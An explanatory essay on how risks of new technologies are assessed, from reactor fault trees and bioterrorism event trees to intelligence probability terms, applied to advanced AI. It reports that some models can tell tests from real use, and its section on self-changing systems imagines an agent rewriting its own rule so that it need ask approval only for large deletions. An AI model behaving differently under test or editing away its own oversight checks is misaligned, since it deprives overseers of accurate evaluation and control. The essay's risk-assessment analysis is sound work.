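# Assessing the risks of emerging technologies and testing safety measures, applied to advanced AI

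## What does it mean to assess the risk of a new technology?

Technology risk assessment means finding out what harm a technology could do, how likely that harm is, and whether the measures meant to prevent it work. Regulators have done this for decades with nuclear reactors, aircraft and chemical plants. Governments and AI companies are now trying to apply it to advanced AI, which has almost no accident record and whose abilities change within months. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a research synthesis guided by more than 100 experts, describes the resulting problem as an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act before the evidence arrives may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting for it may leave people exposed to serious harm. Risk assessment does not remove the dilemma, but it can separate established facts from guesses.

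### Three questions

Risk analysts have struggled to define "risk". One of the first acts of the Society for Risk Analysis, the field's professional body, was to set up a committee to define the word. According to *The Words of Risk Analysis* (Kaplan, 1997), the committee gave up after four years and advised each author to choose a definition and explain it.

Kaplan had by then helped to write a definition that lasted. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, treated a risk analysis as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and how bad would the consequences be? One set of answers makes a triplet (s, p, x), where s is a scenario, p its probability and x the damage. The risk is the whole collection of triplets:

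R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines risk by the same questions, which it calls the "risk triplet" in its *Probabilistic risk analysis* entry.

People often define risk as probability times consequence, a shortcut Kaplan and Garrick thought misleading. A one-in-ten chance of losing $1,000 and a one-in-a-million chance of losing $100 million both have a product of $100, yet hardly anyone would treat them alike. The objection matters most where the worst outcomes are rare and enormous, as many people fear with AI, because a single product hides those outcomes. Kaplan and Garrick would keep the full list of scenarios, or a curve that plots each level of damage against the chance of exceeding it.

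Other definitions of risk are in use, and the choice affects whose harm gets counted. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) compare two international standards in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers product safety, defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. ISO 31000, which covers the management of organisations, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, including good effects. A company that follows ISO 31000 may end up measuring the risk to its own plans. Touzet and colleagues prefer the safety definition for AI because the harm they worry about falls on society at large.

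### Hazards, safety measures and what remains

A hazard is something that can cause harm, however likely that harm is. Kaplan and Garrick give the example of the ocean, which is a hazard to anyone crossing it but a much greater risk to someone in a rowboat than to a passenger on the liner *Queen Elizabeth*. In their notation, a hazard is a list of scenarios and the damage from each, without the probabilities.

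The liner is a safety measure, meaning anything people do to lower a risk, whether technical or organisational. In AI, "safeguard" has a narrower meaning: a safety measure built into or around an AI system to prevent misuse or unwanted actions, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons. Kaplan and Garrick held that adding protection can make a risk as small as people like but never zero. The risk that remains once safety measures are in place is called residual risk.

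Assessors therefore have two jobs, estimating a risk and testing whether a given measure lowers it. Kaplan's own example of a triplet is a fire with a likelihood of 0.01% that would cost $100,000 and injure two people. Add a sprinkler, with made-up figures, and the list changes:

| | What can go wrong | How likely | How bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sprinkler | Fire | 0.01% | $100,000, two injuries |
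| Sprinkler | Fire, sprinkler works | 0.009% | $5,000 |
| Sprinkler | Fire, sprinkler fails | 0.001% | $100,000, two injuries |
| Sprinkler | No fire, sprinkler leaks | 0.1% | $5,000 |

The last three rows together make up the residual risk. The chance of injury has dropped tenfold, and most of the expected financial loss now comes from the sprinkler. Safety measures introduce new failures, which is one reason to test them.

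Assessing a risk and testing a safety measure also require different evidence. Fire records can show how often fires start, but finding a blocked sprinkler valve requires testing the sprinkler. Similarly, if an AI company reports that its filter stops 99% of dangerous requests, the remaining risk still depends on how many people send such requests and what the 1% that get through would enable them to do.

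Assessing a risk does not determine whether it is worth taking. Kaplan and Garrick argued that no risk is acceptable in isolation, because a rational person accepts a risk only for the benefits that come with it, and only if there is no cheaper or safer way to get them.

### Where the evidence comes from

Assessors fill in the triplets from the track record, experiments and expert judgement, all of which are available for a mature technology. Kaplan and Garrick describe an analyst estimating how often the turbine at one power plant will shut down unexpectedly. The analyst can combine general knowledge of the design, the plant's own history and the history of similar turbines using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability as evidence comes in. Where a system has many parts, engineers split the accident into steps using diagrams called fault trees and event trees, and look for the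 track record of each part.

A new technology has had little time to fail, so its record of failures is short, and for AI the record is also patchy. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, notes that databases of AI incidents suffer from selective reporting and seldom detail the tools or abilities involved. Standard registers of software vulnerabilities typically omit AI's role in an attack, even when other sources confirm it. The existing records also come from older systems, which may differ greatly from the one being assessed.

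The lack of an accident record also weakens the remaining evidence. Developers run many experiments on AI models, mostly benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. Jackson and colleagues consider these results useful signs that a model has an ability, but poor measures of how likely or how harmful its use would be. Without past accidents, nobody can check which scores were associated with harm. Bengio and colleagues also warn that some models can now distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed. Experts can provide estimates where data are missing, as they have long done in other fields, but their biases affect the probabilities they give. Jackson and colleagues point out that experts also struggle when they have no earlier data to calibrate their estimates against.

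Some scenarios will be missing from the list. Critics raised this objection to the first big study of reactor accidents, and Kaplan and Garrick responded by adding an entry called "other" and giving it a probability like the rest. We always have one piece of evidence about this entry, which is that no such accident has happened yet, since otherwise it would be on the list under its own name.

How much that evidence is worth depends on how long people have been watching. Suppose an analyst starts with no opinion, treating every yearly probability of the accident between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After n years without the accident, Bayes' theorem gives a 1/(n + 2) chance that it will happen in the next year. Ten thousand reactor-years without it give about 0.01%. Three years give 20%, which hardly anyone would believe, since it reflects the analyst's starting assumption far more than the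 three years of evidence.

*Dark Speculation* (2025) goes further and questions whether probability still has much meaning here, since many of the harms that frontier AI might cause have neither happened nor been meaningfully imagined. Kaplan and Garrick would have disagreed, because they saw probability as the tool for handling a lack of data. They are right that a decision-maker has to weigh the unlisted scenarios somehow, since leaving them out amounts to giving them a probability of zero. But for a new technology, the probability in the "other" row is mostly assumption, and the assessment should label it that way.

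### Chance and ignorance

People can be unsure about the future because of chance variation or because they lack knowledge. A coin toss is a case of chance variation, since someone who has tossed a fair coin ten thousand times still cannot predict the next throw. Kaplan and Garrick illustrate lack of knowledge with a case from Los Angeles, where some people put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. If asked whether it was risky to reach inside, he would have said of course not. Nothing about the mailbox was random by then, and he could have found the snake by looking.

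Distinguishing ignorance from chance matters because more research can reduce only ignorance. Kaplan uses a separate term for each. A frequency describes how often something happens over many repetitions, and a probability expresses a degree of confidence, which is all that anyone can have about a one-off event such as a mission to Mars. Often an assessor needs both. For example, a reactor part fails at some rate that nobody knows exactly, so the right answer is a probability distribution over the possible rates.

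With AI, most of the uncertainty comes from ignorance. Touzet and colleagues trace this ignorance to the lack of historical data, gaps in the analysis so far, companies' control over access to their models, and how developers build those models. An engineer designs an aircraft part by part and can explain what each part does. An AI developer sets up an automatic procedure that adjusts billions or trillions of numbers until the model performs well on its training data, and this procedure produces no blueprint of how the model works. Much of this ignorance could in principle be removed, unlike the uncertainty about a coin toss, but so far nobody has done so.

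### Capability and risk

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. The best-known kind is the large language model, which is trained on vast amounts of text and can write, program and answer expert questions. A capability is a task that a model can perform and how well it performs it. Companies test models for dangerous capabilities before releasing them, and headline writers tend to treat a high score as a danger in itself.

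Jackson and colleagues and Touzet and colleagues both treat capabilities as sources of risk, not as risks themselves. In the terms above, a capability is a hazard. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives an example. The hazard is a model with knowledge useful for biological or chemical weapons, the event is the release of such an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. The path from hazard to event involves a person who wants to release the agent, gets help from the model, obtains materials, succeeds in the laboratory and escapes notice. If every step is necessary, the probability of a release is no higher than the probability of the least likely step, however capable the model is.

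The model's contribution to such a chain is its uplift, or how much more a person can do with the AI system than with the tools already available. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that researchers on human performance use the word for any measurable gain from AI access, while safety researchers ask mainly whether the gain creates or amplifies a risk. Both uses need a baseline for comparison.

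Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, measured uplift directly. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work, without human help, through tasks that stand in for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. A randomly chosen half could use only the internet, and the rest could use both the internet and leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Models of this class outperform experts on written biology tests, but only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks in the laboratory (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The models often produced wrong genetic sequences and recommended wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

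The trial used laboratory tasks as a stand-in for an attack, and its results don't rule out a real effect. With nine successes in all, the data are compatible with anything from a large reduction to a 2.6-fold increase. People with AI did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%, just short of statistical significance) and tended to get further through the steps of each task. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact, their best estimate was a 1.4-fold gain, again with wide uncertainty. The models date from mid-2025, and newer ones may do better. The trial used versions without the usual safety filters, so it provides evidence about the hazard and uplift but not about safeguards.

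There is still a fair case for watching capabilities, because a developer can measure what a model does but can hardly measure how many people would misuse it. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices making biological weapons. That was a reasonable decision to make without knowing the rest of the chain from capability to harm. It becomes a mistake only when someone treats the test score as the size of the danger. Uplift may also become harder to measure. Jackson and colleagues expect that, as AI spreads into ordinary work in ways that are hard to see, there will be little data on attacks made without it to use as a baseline.

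### Systems that change themselves

The discussion so far has assumed that the technology being assessed stays the same, but some AI systems may change themselves. Suppose a company runs an agent, meaning an AI model with tools and the freedom to carry out long tasks. The agent reads a file of standing instructions at the start of each job and may edit it. One line tells it to ask a person before it deletes anything. Evaluators test the agent on Monday, and it asks every time. That night, after waiting repeatedly for approvals during a long clean-up job, it rewrites the line so that it need ask only about large deletions. The underlying model is the same on Tuesday. But Jackson and colleagues argue that assessors should judge the whole system, including its tools and surrounding software, and that system has changed without any engineer touching it. This is an example of self-change, which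 covers any change to an AI system's weights (the numbers that training sets), memory, code, tools or successor that the system itself makes or largely directs. For every test in use, assessors therefore need to ask how long, and after which changes, the result still describes the running system.

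## How have governments assessed earlier technologies, and how well did it work?

Nuclear reactors should be easier to assess than AI because they do not rewrite their own instructions, but in the early 1970s they still lacked an accident record from which to estimate risk. About 50 commercial plants were running in the United States, and no core had melted in some 200 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year). The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, wanted to convince the public that accidents were very unlikely, according to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) history. It recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, who proposed adding up the probabilities of countless chains of component failures, as Wellock recounts in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. His team of about 60 people took three years and some $4 million to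 produce what became the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975).

### The Reactor Safety Study

Rasmussen's team used both fault trees and event trees. A fault tree starts from a failure and works backwards to its causes. One small example in the study begins with the loss of electric power to a reactor's safety systems, which need alternating current to run and direct current for the controls that switch them on. Losing either is enough, so the analyst adds the two probabilities. Alternating current can come from the grid or from the plant's own diesel generators, and only the loss of both cuts it off, so there the analyst multiplies. The study's example gives 0.001 for each kind of current. The figures for the grid and the diesels are illustrative:

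- Safety systems lose electric power: 0.001 + 0.001 = 0.002
  - Alternating current fails: 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001
    - The grid fails: 0.02
    - The diesel generators fail: 0.05
  - Direct current fails: 0.001

The team extended each tree downwards until it reached parts with a failure record, such as pumps, valves and relays, and included operators' mistakes and time when equipment was out for maintenance. Much of the data came from fossil-fuel and chemical plants, because reactors had not run long enough to supply most of the failure rates. The rates were typically uncertain by a factor of 10 or 100.

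An event tree runs forwards from an initial fault and branches each time a safety system works or fails. Suppose a pressurized-water reactor, the commonest American type, loses grid power. It shuts down, but the fuel keeps producing heat, and a backup called auxiliary feedwater has to carry that heat away. If the backup fails, the operators have about an hour to get the grid back. Rasmussen's team estimated 0.2 grid losses a year, a 0.00015 chance that the backup would then fail, and a 0.2 chance that power would not return in time:

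| After the grid fails | Calculation | Per reactor-year | Core melts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup works | 0.2 × 0.99985 | about 0.2 | No |
| Backup fails, power returns in time | 0.2 × 0.00015 × 0.8 | 24 in a million | No |
| Backup fails, power does not return in time | 0.2 × 0.00015 × 0.2 | 6 in a million | Yes |

Multiplying probabilities is valid only if each one accounts for the failures before it. When the grid was working, the backup's chance of failure was 0.00004. Without the grid, its electric pumps relied on the diesels, and at the plant the team modelled, two reactors shared one diesel. Using the 0.00004 figure after a grid failure would have made the accident look almost four times rarer. Events outside the plant can cause more serious linked failures. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, an earthquake cut the grid connection, the tsunami that followed flooded most of the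 diesels, and three cores melted.

Adding up all the sequences gave about one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, or a 1 in 200 chance each year for the 100 plants expected by about 1980. Most melts would kill nobody. The chance that an accident at any of the 100 plants would kill 1,000 people or more within a short time was estimated at one in a million a year, the same as the chance that a meteorite would. The executive summary, the part most people read, included that comparison.

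Critics attacked the study, and the NRC, which had taken it over in 1975, asked a panel under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. The panel included past critics, past defenders and newcomers. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the method sound but the execution poor. They could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, but they were certain that Rasmussen's team had understated the uncertainty. The data were thin, some of the statistics were wrong, and the treatment of failures with a shared cause was inadequate. They also doubted that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as the study claimed. One omission tended to overstate the risk, because the team had given operators no credit for improvising, as they did during the 1975 fire that burned through control cables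 at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that melts were much rarer than the short operating record already implied.

Lewis was asked on *Nuclear Reactors*, a television programme from The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, whether the findings might be right but impossible to check by measurement. "That's exactly right," he answered. The Commission disavowed the executive summary. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, an industry-side reply from a firm that had worked on the original study, concluded that the study's average estimate was 12 times too high and its error bars 13 times too small. It therefore agreed with the Lewis Committee that the study was overconfident.

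Six months after the review, on 28 March 1979, the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its normal feedwater. A relief valve stuck open, and cooling water drained out through it. The operators mistakenly believed the reactor held too much water and cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted, though little radioactivity escaped. Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC was neglecting one of the study's main findings, that much of the risk came from unplanned shutdowns, small leaks and human error. The accident involved all three, and the NRC history credits it with rescuing the study.

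The study's main estimate, one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, held up less well. American plants had run for roughly 430 reactor-years by then, so the estimate implied about a 2% chance of a melt in that time. In *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, Minarick and Kukielka (1982) used incident reports to estimate the chance of severe core damage, a somewhat wider category than a melt, at between 1 in 600 and 1 in 220 per reactor-year. That is 30 to 90 times the study's figure. Most of the estimated risk came from Three Mile Island, the Browns Ferry fire and a 1978 loss of instruments at Rancho Seco in California. The industry disputed the estimate.

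By 2020 American plants had passed 4,500 reactor-years without another melt, which brought the record closer to the prediction. One melt in 4,500 reactor-years is still more than four times the predicted rate, but even if the prediction was right, there was about a one in five chance of at least one melt by then. Owners also changed their plants and training after 1979, so the later record comes from safer reactors than the ones Rasmussen's team modelled. The record still can't show whether the 1975 estimate was right.

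The study was more useful for showing what needed fixing. At the pressurized-water plant, the team found that two valves in a row kept high-pressure water out of a low-pressure cooling system, and that one could fail open without anyone knowing. If the other then broke, the accident would disable the cooling system and open a path around the containment building. The team calculated that this sequence was the main contributor to the largest potential releases of radioactivity, and that a monthly test would make it about 20 times rarer. By 1978 the affected plants had dealt with the problem, and neither finding nor fixing it had depended on the figure of 1 in 20,000.

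Lewis and colleagues likewise recommended using the method to set priorities for research and inspection, and warned against relying on its absolute numbers. The NRC now combines calculated probabilities with engineering judgement when it regulates. The data behind these calculations are still disputed. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, complained that plants' risk assessments assume workers make far fewer mistakes than operating experience shows.

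### An adversary who adapts

Rasmussen's team left deliberate acts out of its calculations, but a bioterrorism assessment is almost entirely about them. In 2004, three years after letters containing anthrax killed five Americans, President George W. Bush ordered regular assessments of biological threats, and the Department of Homeland Security finished the first in 2006. It covered 28 pathogens and toxins. For each, analysts built an event tree of about 17 steps, from a group's decision to attack, through obtaining the agent, to releasing it. Experts supplied many of the probabilities. Separate models estimated the casualties, and the department used the results to rank the agents by risk.

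The department asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review the method. In its 2008 report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment: A Call for Change*, the Council's committee said that mathematical and statistical mistakes had corrupted the results and that the models were far more detailed than the data could support. Its main objection was that an event tree treats an attacker's choices as events with fixed probabilities, like valve failures, whereas terrorists watch what the defenders do and change their plans.

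Suppose, for example, that experts give a 70% chance that an attacker would use agent A, which would kill 10,000 people, and a 30% chance of agent B, which would kill 6,000. The expected toll of an attack is 8,800. A new vaccine would cut deaths from A to 1,000. If the probabilities stay fixed, the expected toll falls to 2,500, and the vaccine appears to save 6,300 lives. But an attacker who learns about the vaccine would switch to B and kill 6,000 people, so the vaccine would save only 2,800 lives. Assuming fixed probabilities therefore more than doubles the vaccine's estimated benefit, and might lead the government to buy it ahead of a measure that works against both agents.

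The committee wanted the department to model terrorists as intelligent opponents pursuing their own aims. One way is to work out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then choose the defence that leaves the attacker worst off. This requires knowing the attacker's aims and abilities, and it can overestimate the attacker. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, yet its attempts to spread anthrax in 1993 caused no known deaths, partly because it used a harmless vaccine strain. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defended event trees as one useful tool among several. Event trees are useful because analysts building them have to list the steps in an attack and find those where it is easiest to stop. But a tree can't show how much safer a new defence makes people unless someone re-estimates the attacker's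 choices after each change.

The department later produced more editions. The United States has had no mass-casualty biological attack since the first edition. This supports neither the department nor its critics, because such attacks are rare and there would probably have been none whichever side was right.

### Leaks from laboratories

Two American assessments of laboratory accidents had trouble accounting for laboratory workers, even though a laboratory has no opponent in the usual sense and its filters, seals and waste treatment can all be tested.

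The Department of Homeland Security planned the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility in Manhattan, Kansas, to replace an ageing laboratory on Plum Island, New York. The facility would study foot-and-mouth disease, a highly contagious viral disease of cattle and pigs, in a major cattle-raising region. Congress required a risk assessment of the site and a review of it by the National Research Council. By the department's 2010 figures, the chance that an escaped virus would infect animals outside the laboratory at some point in 50 years was nearly 70%, or about 2.4% a year if the risk were constant. The department put the cost of such an outbreak at $9 billion to $50 billion. The reviewers thought the true risks and costs could well be higher.

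In 2012 the department published a revised assessment that put the 50-year chance at 0.11%, more than 600 times lower. The design had improved, but a second Research Council committee did not believe that this explained the drop. It judged that the assessment used overly optimistic and unsupported rates of human error, assumed that too little infectious material was available to escape, and dealt poorly with failures that depend on one another. When an estimate multiplies many factors together, modest changes to each can produce a drop this large. Halving ten factors, for example, cuts the result by a factor of about 1,000.

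In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a site at Pirbright in England, probably through damaged drains, and infected nearby farms. One leak is not enough to establish a rate, but it makes the estimated 0.11% chance of a leak from the Kansas laboratory over 50 years hard to accept without strong evidence about drains, staff and other possible causes. The US government built the laboratory anyway and dedicated it in 2023.

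The second assessment dealt with gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that give a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals. *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) put the chance of causing a pandemic at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 for each year that a laboratory did such work. Ron Fouchier, who had made bird flu transmissible between ferrets, calculated that his own laboratory would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. The estimates differ by a factor of at least three million. Much of the gap arose because Fouchier multiplied in extra factors for his laboratory's precautions, such as vaccinated staff and protective equipment.

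The US government paused funding for some of these experiments in October 2014 and commissioned a study of their risks and benefits from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Its *Risk and Benefit Analysis of Gain of Function Research* (2016) ran to about 1,000 pages. The analysts could not predict the absolute frequency of accidents because too little was known about how often laboratory workers make mistakes. So they mostly compared each modified virus with its natural relatives, which laboratories already handled, and concluded that only a few kinds of modification would add much risk. They described the benefits mostly in words because nobody could say how many lives a particular experiment would save by contributing to a future vaccine.

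Comparing the two viruses was a sensible way to handle the missing data, since an unknown error rate that affects both equally cancels out. But a ratio of their risks doesn't show whether the natural virus was already too dangerous to handle. The funding pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted case-by-case review of proposed experiments.

### Calculations that a catastrophe is impossible

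Scientists have sometimes claimed that an accident was impossible. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to make its nitrogen nuclei fuse, in a reaction that would spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe's calculations soon persuaded his colleagues that it would not, and they tested the first bomb in July 1945. In *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller (1946) compared the energy that fusion would release at a range of temperatures with the energy that the hot gas would radiate away. Even with generous assumptions about the reaction, the losses were larger, so the reaction would die out. They still called for further work, because the argument was complex and its experimental basis unsatisfactory.

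Particle colliders raised similar worries about half a century later. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York in 2000 and the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva in 2008, some people feared that collisions might create a black hole or a form of matter that would consume the Earth. Physicists reviewed both machines and relied heavily on a natural experiment. Cosmic rays, some with more energy than any collider provides, have struck the Earth and the Moon for billions of years without destroying them. The argument had a gap, because debris from a cosmic ray usually flies on into space, while a collider could leave something slow enough for the Earth to capture. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical Implications of Hypothetical Stable TeV-Scale Black Holes*, closed much of this gap by showing that white dwarfs and neutron stars have also survived, though they are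 dense enough to stop a black hole produced by a cosmic ray.

Nobody can check such a claim by waiting for accidents. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, argued that the reader of a safety calculation should therefore ask how likely the calculation is to be wrong. A mistake could lie in the theory, in the model of the particular situation or in the arithmetic. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

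P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. Give the report a one in a thousand chance of being flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand risk of catastrophe:

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The estimated risk is one in a million, a thousand times the reported risk, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Finding an error or ruling one out would therefore change the estimate far more than making the report's own figure a hundred times smaller, which would barely affect it.

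Expert physicists can be wrong about how a new weapon will behave. In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, that its designers expected to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because lithium-7, a form of lithium in the fuel, contributed to the reaction when they had assumed it would not. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

The weak point in the formula is the estimate of the risk if the argument is wrong. A flawed argument can still reach a true conclusion, and most flaws in a collider report would not mean that the Earth was in danger. An estimate of one in a thousand for this risk therefore needs a justification, or the method will make every reassuring paper alarming. A second argument that does not share the first one's assumptions also greatly lowers the estimated risk. If each argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed,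 the chance that both are is one in a million. If the risk when both are flawed is still one in a thousand, the contribution from mistakes drops to one in a billion. The collider reviews justify only part of this reduction, because several of their arguments depend on the same physics.

The formula matters more when the claimed probability is smaller. Adding one in a million to the Reactor Safety Study's core-melt estimate would raise it only from 50 to 51 in a million. But the study also put the worst accident it reported, with 3,300 early deaths, at about one in a billion per reactor-year. No plausible level of confidence in the study could justify an estimate that low.

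### When the methods worked

The methods did best where analysts knew the ways in which a system could fail, could test its parts and faced nobody trying to defeat it. No case met all three conditions:

| | Ways to fail known | Parts testable | No adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors | Mostly, with fires and shared causes poorly covered | Equipment yes, operators less so | Only because the study left out sabotage |
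| Bioterrorism | Partly | A few steps, such as how an aerosol spreads | No |
| Virus laboratories | Mostly | Equipment yes, staff error rates largely unknown | Mostly |
| Colliders and atmospheric ignition | Only those that theory suggests | The physics, but not the catastrophe | Yes |

Missing data on human error made the estimates for laboratories vary by factors of hundreds or millions, and the presence of an adversary undermined estimates of how much defences would help. Even when the final probability was unreliable, breaking a system into steps could reveal a weak valve or an unsupported assumption.

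Advanced AI meets the conditions less well than reactors did. Jackson and colleagues point out that its developers can't list its failure modes in advance. People will also try to misuse it, and its internal parts have no separate failure rates to look up. For these reasons, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) keeps the step-by-step structure but has assessors estimate probabilities in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of precisely.

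## How do governments and intelligence agencies judge what they cannot test?

Rasmussen's team could visit a reactor and count its valves, but intelligence analysts judging a rival's weapons programme may have only some photographs, a few intercepted messages, a defector's story and a rough idea of what the rival has bought. The rival may also be trying to fool them. From this evidence the analysts write an estimate, a judgement of what is probably true or will probably happen.

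Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates office from 1952 to 1967, distinguished two kinds of unknowns in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). Some facts are hidden but knowable, such as how many bombs a country owns, and a good spy can find them out. Nobody can yet know others, such as whether the country's leaders will attack next year if they haven't made up their minds.

### Three estimates that went wrong

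On 1 July 1949 the CIA judged that the Soviet Union could have an atomic bomb by mid-1950 at the earliest, and most probably by mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. An American aircraft picked up the fallout over the Pacific five days later, but on 20 September, while other officials were studying the samples, the CIA issued an estimate that repeated both dates. The analysts had reasoned largely from Soviet uranium supplies, which they underestimated, and they did not know how much time Soviet scientists had saved by obtaining the design of the American plutonium bomb from spies. A forecaster can reason well and still miss a most probable date by years, but an earliest possible date should hold even if everything goes well for the rival. The CIA's earliest date did not allow for the possibility that the Soviet Union had more uranium than estimated or had stolen bomb designs.

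A decade later American analysts erred in the other direction. In early 1960 they expected the Soviet Union to have 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles on launchers by mid-1961. By September 1961, using photographs from the first spy satellites, they had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25. They had based the earlier estimate mainly on how many missiles Soviet factories could produce, but Soviet leaders had decided to build only a few of a clumsy early model and wait for a better one.

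The third case is the US intelligence estimate of October 2002, which stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. Analysts had underestimated the nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and by 2002 they assumed that Iraq was hiding its weapons programmes. When they found little evidence, they took that as a sign of good concealment, so hardly any observation could have changed their minds. Much of the evidence that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories came from one defector, codenamed Curveball, who later admitted making it up.

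The Iraq analysts also built judgements on top of other judgements and lost track of the uncertainty in each. If a conclusion needs three independent judgements to be right, and each is 80% likely, the conclusion is 51% likely. No general rule about rivals would have fixed all the estimates of 1949, 1960 and 2002. An analyst who learned from the first to assume that rivals are further ahead than they look would have done worse on the other two.

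### Putting odds into words

In 1951 the CIA's estimates office wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by Soviet allies that year was "a serious possibility". A State Department official asked Kent what the phrase meant. Kent said he meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

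The Defense Intelligence Agency tried putting percentages into two of its main product lines in January 1976, according to a CIA history, but words remained the norm. The National Intelligence University lists the 2002 Iraq estimate among those that expressed confidence in their judgements without explaining what the levels of confidence meant. In 2004 Congress required agencies to check that their reports express uncertainty properly. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American agencies, now sets the rules in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. Analysts who state a likelihood must use one of seven terms or its listed synonym, and each term stands for a range. British analysts use a similar "probability yardstick", described in the UK Government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment*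 (2025):

| American term | Range | British term | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
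| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

A 40% chance is therefore "unlikely" in Washington and a "realistic possibility" in London, which matters when the two governments share reports.

Both countries treat confidence separately from likelihood. Confidence describes the strength of the evidence and reasoning behind an estimate. An analyst can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. The same analyst might put the chance that a rumour about a secret laboratory is true at 50%, but with low confidence, because one more report could change the figure considerably. British analysts rate their confidence high, moderate or low based on their information, the rigour of their analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. On a subject that changes as fast as AI, even a well-informed analyst may have to report low confidence.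 ODNI also requires American analysts to separate evidence from assumptions, explain what would follow if an assumption were wrong and, where appropriate, name the signs that would change their judgement. An estimate written to those rules in 1949 would have had to explain how much the dates depended on assumptions about Soviet uranium.

The rules help only if readers understand the terms. David Budescu and colleagues tested a similar scale, used by the UN's climate panel, on members of the public in 24 countries. People took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended, but came closer to the intended meanings when the numbers appeared beside the words. Supervisors also have trouble telling whether a report meets the standards. According to the editorial *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Marcoci and colleagues found that single raters applied the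 American standards unreliably and that a dependable assessment required at least three.

Training can also push analysts in the wrong direction. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, point out that agencies warn analysts against overconfidence, while studies have found that their strategic forecasts are underconfident. An underconfident analyst might call something "likely" when events of that kind nearly always happen. More warnings about overconfidence would make such analysts' reports even vaguer.

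### Testing the analysts' methods

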